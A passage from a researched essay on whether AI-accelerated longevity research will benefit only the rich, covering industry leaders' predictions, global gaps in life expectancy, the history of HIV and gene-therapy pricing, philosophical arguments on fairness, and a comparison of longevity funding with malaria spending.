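The heads of AI companies have made the largest promises. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that AI could compress a century of biology into five to ten years and that human lifespan might double to about 150. He noted that life expectancy had already nearly doubled in the twentieth century. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the American programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help end all disease, perhaps "within the next decade or so".

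It is too early to call either prediction wrong. Amodei's five to ten years start when "powerful AI" arrives, which he thought could be as early as 2026. There has been progress since he wrote. In August 2025 OpenAI and Retro reported that a specialised model had redesigned two of Yamanaka's proteins, and that the new versions produced over fifty times as much of certain signs of reprogramming in cells in a dish as the originals did. The same summer, the company Insilico published a trial of a drug for lung scarring in only 71 patients. AI had picked the drug's target and designed the molecule. Over twelve weeks, patients on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis also runs, had hoped to begin human trials in 2025 but postponed them to the end of 2026.

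As far as anyone can tell, none of these people has lived longer yet. Showing that a drug adds ten years to a sixty-year-old's life takes decades, whereas a mathematical proof can be checked the day a model writes it. Amodei wrote that reliable biological markers of ageing would let researchers find out much sooner. Those markers exist in rough form, but scientists do not yet agree that lowering them extends life.

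In 2024, the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and his colleagues found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in the longest-lived populations. They thought it unlikely that more than 15% of women or 5% of men in any group would reach 100 this century unless medicine learns to slow ageing itself, which is what Altos and the others are trying to do. Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122, still holds the record for the longest life.

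In the same essay, Amodei said he was less confident that AI would reduce inequality than that it would produce the inventions.

### The gap that already exists

The United Nations estimated that a child born in 2023 could expect to live to almost 85 in Japan, nearly 78 in Peru and about 54 in Nigeria. The gap of about thirty years between Japan and Nigeria is larger than the gain any serious longevity company promises, and most of it could be closed with existing science.

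Life expectancy also varies widely within countries. *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States* (Chetty et al., 2016) matched tax records to deaths. At forty, men in the richest 1% could expect to live 14.6 years longer than men in the poorest 1%, and for women the gap was 10.1 years. Between 2001 and 2014, the richest 5% of men gained 2.3 years of life expectancy, while the poorest 5% gained 0.3. In England, where hospital care is free, men in the most deprived tenth of areas still die about ten years sooner than men in the least deprived tenth.

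Treatment explains only part of this. Rich and poor Americans also differ a great deal in smoking, diet and dangerous work, and illness can make people poor. But the figures make one version of Leo's worry hard to dismiss, because rich people have gained most of the extra years of life without an immortality drug.

### HIV drugs and gene therapies

Whether only the rich can get a new treatment depends on how doctors deliver it, who may copy it and how hard people fight over its price. HIV drugs are the best-known example of a treatment that spread beyond the rich.

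In 1996 doctors showed that a combination of drugs could keep people with HIV alive. The treatment cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year, and most people with the virus lived in Africa. When South Africa passed a law to make cheaper medicines available, 39 drug companies went to court to stop it. In February 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a copy of the combination to Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 a year. The companies dropped their case that April after protests around the world, and in November the members of the World Trade Organization agreed that patent rules should not prevent countries from protecting public health. The Global Fund and the American programme PEPFAR then paid for the pills on a large scale.

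The standard combination of HIV drugs now costs poor countries about $40 per patient a year. In 2024, some 31.6 million of the roughly 41 million people with HIV were taking treatment. In 2003, around 100,000 people were being treated in all of sub-Saharan Africa.

The rich paid for HIV drugs first and everyone else got them later, but something like ten million people died of AIDS between the discovery of the treatment and 2003. The price fell because Indian law at the time let companies copy the drugs and because campaigners made it embarrassing to stop them.

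The fight over access to HIV drugs also continues. Lenacapavir, an injection that almost completely prevents infection for six months, went on sale in the United States in 2025 at about $28,000 a year. Generic manufacturers have promised to sell it for $40 a year from 2027 in the 120 countries covered by a licence from its maker, Gilead. When Gilead signed that licence in 2024, it left out Peru, although Peruvians had taken part in one of the main trials. Middle-income countries like Peru often don't qualify for the lowest prices and can't afford American ones.

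Gene therapies have spread far less. Casgevy, which American regulators approved in December 2023, can stop the pain attacks caused by sickle-cell disease, but its list price is $2.2 million. More than three-quarters of babies with the disease are born in sub-Saharan Africa, where almost nobody can get it. Many African children do not even get hydroxyurea, an old, cheap pill that makes the attacks less frequent.

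Removing the patent would not bring Casgevy to a clinic in northern Nigeria, because the treatment requires a specialised laboratory and weeks of hospital care. Technicians collect each patient's stem cells, edit them in the laboratory and send them back. Doctors must destroy the patient's bone marrow with chemotherapy before returning the cells, and the patient then spends weeks in hospital. No one could provide this care for $350 a year, the price at which Cipla offered its generic HIV drugs.

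The same difference will probably determine who gets longer lives. Rapamycin is already off patent, so if it turns out to work, the rich could not keep it to themselves. Access to a reprogramming treatment that surgeons have to inject organ by organ would be much more like access to Casgevy, at least for the first twenty years. The access claim is therefore wrong as a prediction about every possible treatment, but quite a good prediction about the kind that billionaires are mostly funding.

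### Is it unjust if only some people live longer?

The Dutch ethicists Martien Pijnenburg and Carlo Leget made an argument close to Leo's in *Who Wants to Live Forever?* (2007). They argue that millions of people die before they have had anything like a full life, so research explicitly aimed at adding years for those who already live longest makes an unjust situation worse. They also argue that people find meaning with others rather than by accumulating time, and that pursuing more years distracts from what the years are for. They conclude that such research is morally unacceptable, a stronger claim than any Leo made.

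The British philosopher John Harris had already given the standard answer in *Intimations of Immortality* (2000). If longer life is good, he argued, it is ethically doubtful to deny it to some people because others cannot have it. Hospitals transplant kidneys even though there are not enough for everyone. If one twin has a curable cancer and the other an incurable one, no doctor would let the first twin die for the sake of equality.

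John K. Davis, an American philosopher, worked this out in more detail in *New Methuselahs* (2018). He accepts that people who cannot afford the treatment would suffer from its existence, because dying at eighty is worse when the neighbours live to 120. But he thinks this harm has to be weighed against the years a ban would take away. If ten people in a town of a hundred could afford forty extra years each, a ban would take 400 years of life from them and give the other ninety no extra years. The ban would be justified only if the distress it spared each of the ninety were as bad as losing about four and a half years of life. Davis doubts that it is, and he would rather governments subsidise the treatment than forbid it.

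This seems right to critics of equality and to many egalitarians, as long as the ninety townspeople lose only their peace of mind.

They may well lose more than that, because long lives also bring power. A fortune of $1 billion that grows by 5% a year above inflation becomes about $81 billion in ninety years. If an owner dies every thirty years and the state takes 40% each time, about $17 billion is left. An owner who did not die would have nearly five times as much, and could spend it on newspapers and election campaigns. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that inequality becomes most dangerous when an advantage of one kind buys all the others. On his view, it would be very dangerous if money could buy decades of life in which to earn more money.

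People may worry more about political power than about money. In September 2025 a microphone in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both in their seventies, discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. Harris and Davis can answer that a working democracy can limit terms of office and tax large fortunes, even during their owners' lifetimes if those owners no longer die, but this doesn't help people whose ruler has already abolished term limits.

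The complaint about the aim differs from the others because it would apply even if the treatment harmed nobody. But applying it strictly would rule out far too much. Governments spend well over $100 billion a year on space, many times what investors put into longevity, and Leo addressed the International Astronautical Federation in November. He presumably does not think that building telescopes should be put off until poverty has ended.

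A more careful version is that people who have had only a short life so far should come first. Harris himself described this "fair innings" argument in 1985, with reservations. On this view, everyone has a claim to a normal span of perhaps seventy years, and anything beyond it is a bonus. A five-year-old with malaria therefore has a stronger claim than a seventy-year-old who wants to reach a hundred. Longevity research is still permissible, but it has low priority, and how low depends on what else the money could do.

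### Three billion dollars, spent two ways

Altos started with $3 billion. GiveWell estimates that saving a life from malaria costs about $5,000. At that rate, the same money would save 600,000 children, or 36 million years of life if each lived another sixty years. The real number would be lower, because the cost per life would rise as the cheapest opportunities ran out.

Now suppose the research has some chance of producing a treatment that gives each recipient five extra healthy years. The expected gain in healthy years is that chance times five times the number of people who get the treatment because of this investment. It equals the malaria programme's gain when the chance is 7.2 million divided by that number of people.

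| People who gain five years | Healthy years if it works | Chance needed to match 36 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 million | Impossible, even if success is certain |
| 100 million | 500 million | 7.2% |
| 1 billion | 5 billion | 0.72% |

The comparison depends mainly on how many people would benefit. Scientists might disagree about whether the chance of success is 1% or 10%, but the number of people who benefit could be anywhere from a million to a few billion. If only millionaires benefit, the malaria programme is the better choice no matter how good the researchers are, but if a billion people do, a chance of success below 1% is enough to make the research the better choice.

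The middle column is easy to overstate, though, because it should include only people who would otherwise have gone untreated. If a rival laboratory would have found the same treatment a year later, Altos can take credit for only one year's patients. Ageing kills roughly 36 million people a year. Even if all of them got the treatment in time, the total gain would be about 180 million years of life, and the research would need a 20% chance of success to match the malaria programme. That seems high for a field whose best-known drugs have mostly failed in people.

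The fair innings argument would favour the children even more, because it gives their years more weight than years after seventy. But the investors in Altos would probably never have spent the money on mosquito nets. They hope to make a profit, which they could pay tax on or give away later, and stopping them would not save any children unless the money went to helping them instead.

Funders could plan for wide access to a treatment long before they know whether it works. They could promise now to license it to generic manufacturers, as HIV drug companies eventually did under pressure, and to include countries like Peru in those licenses. They could also pay for Barzilai's metformin trial.
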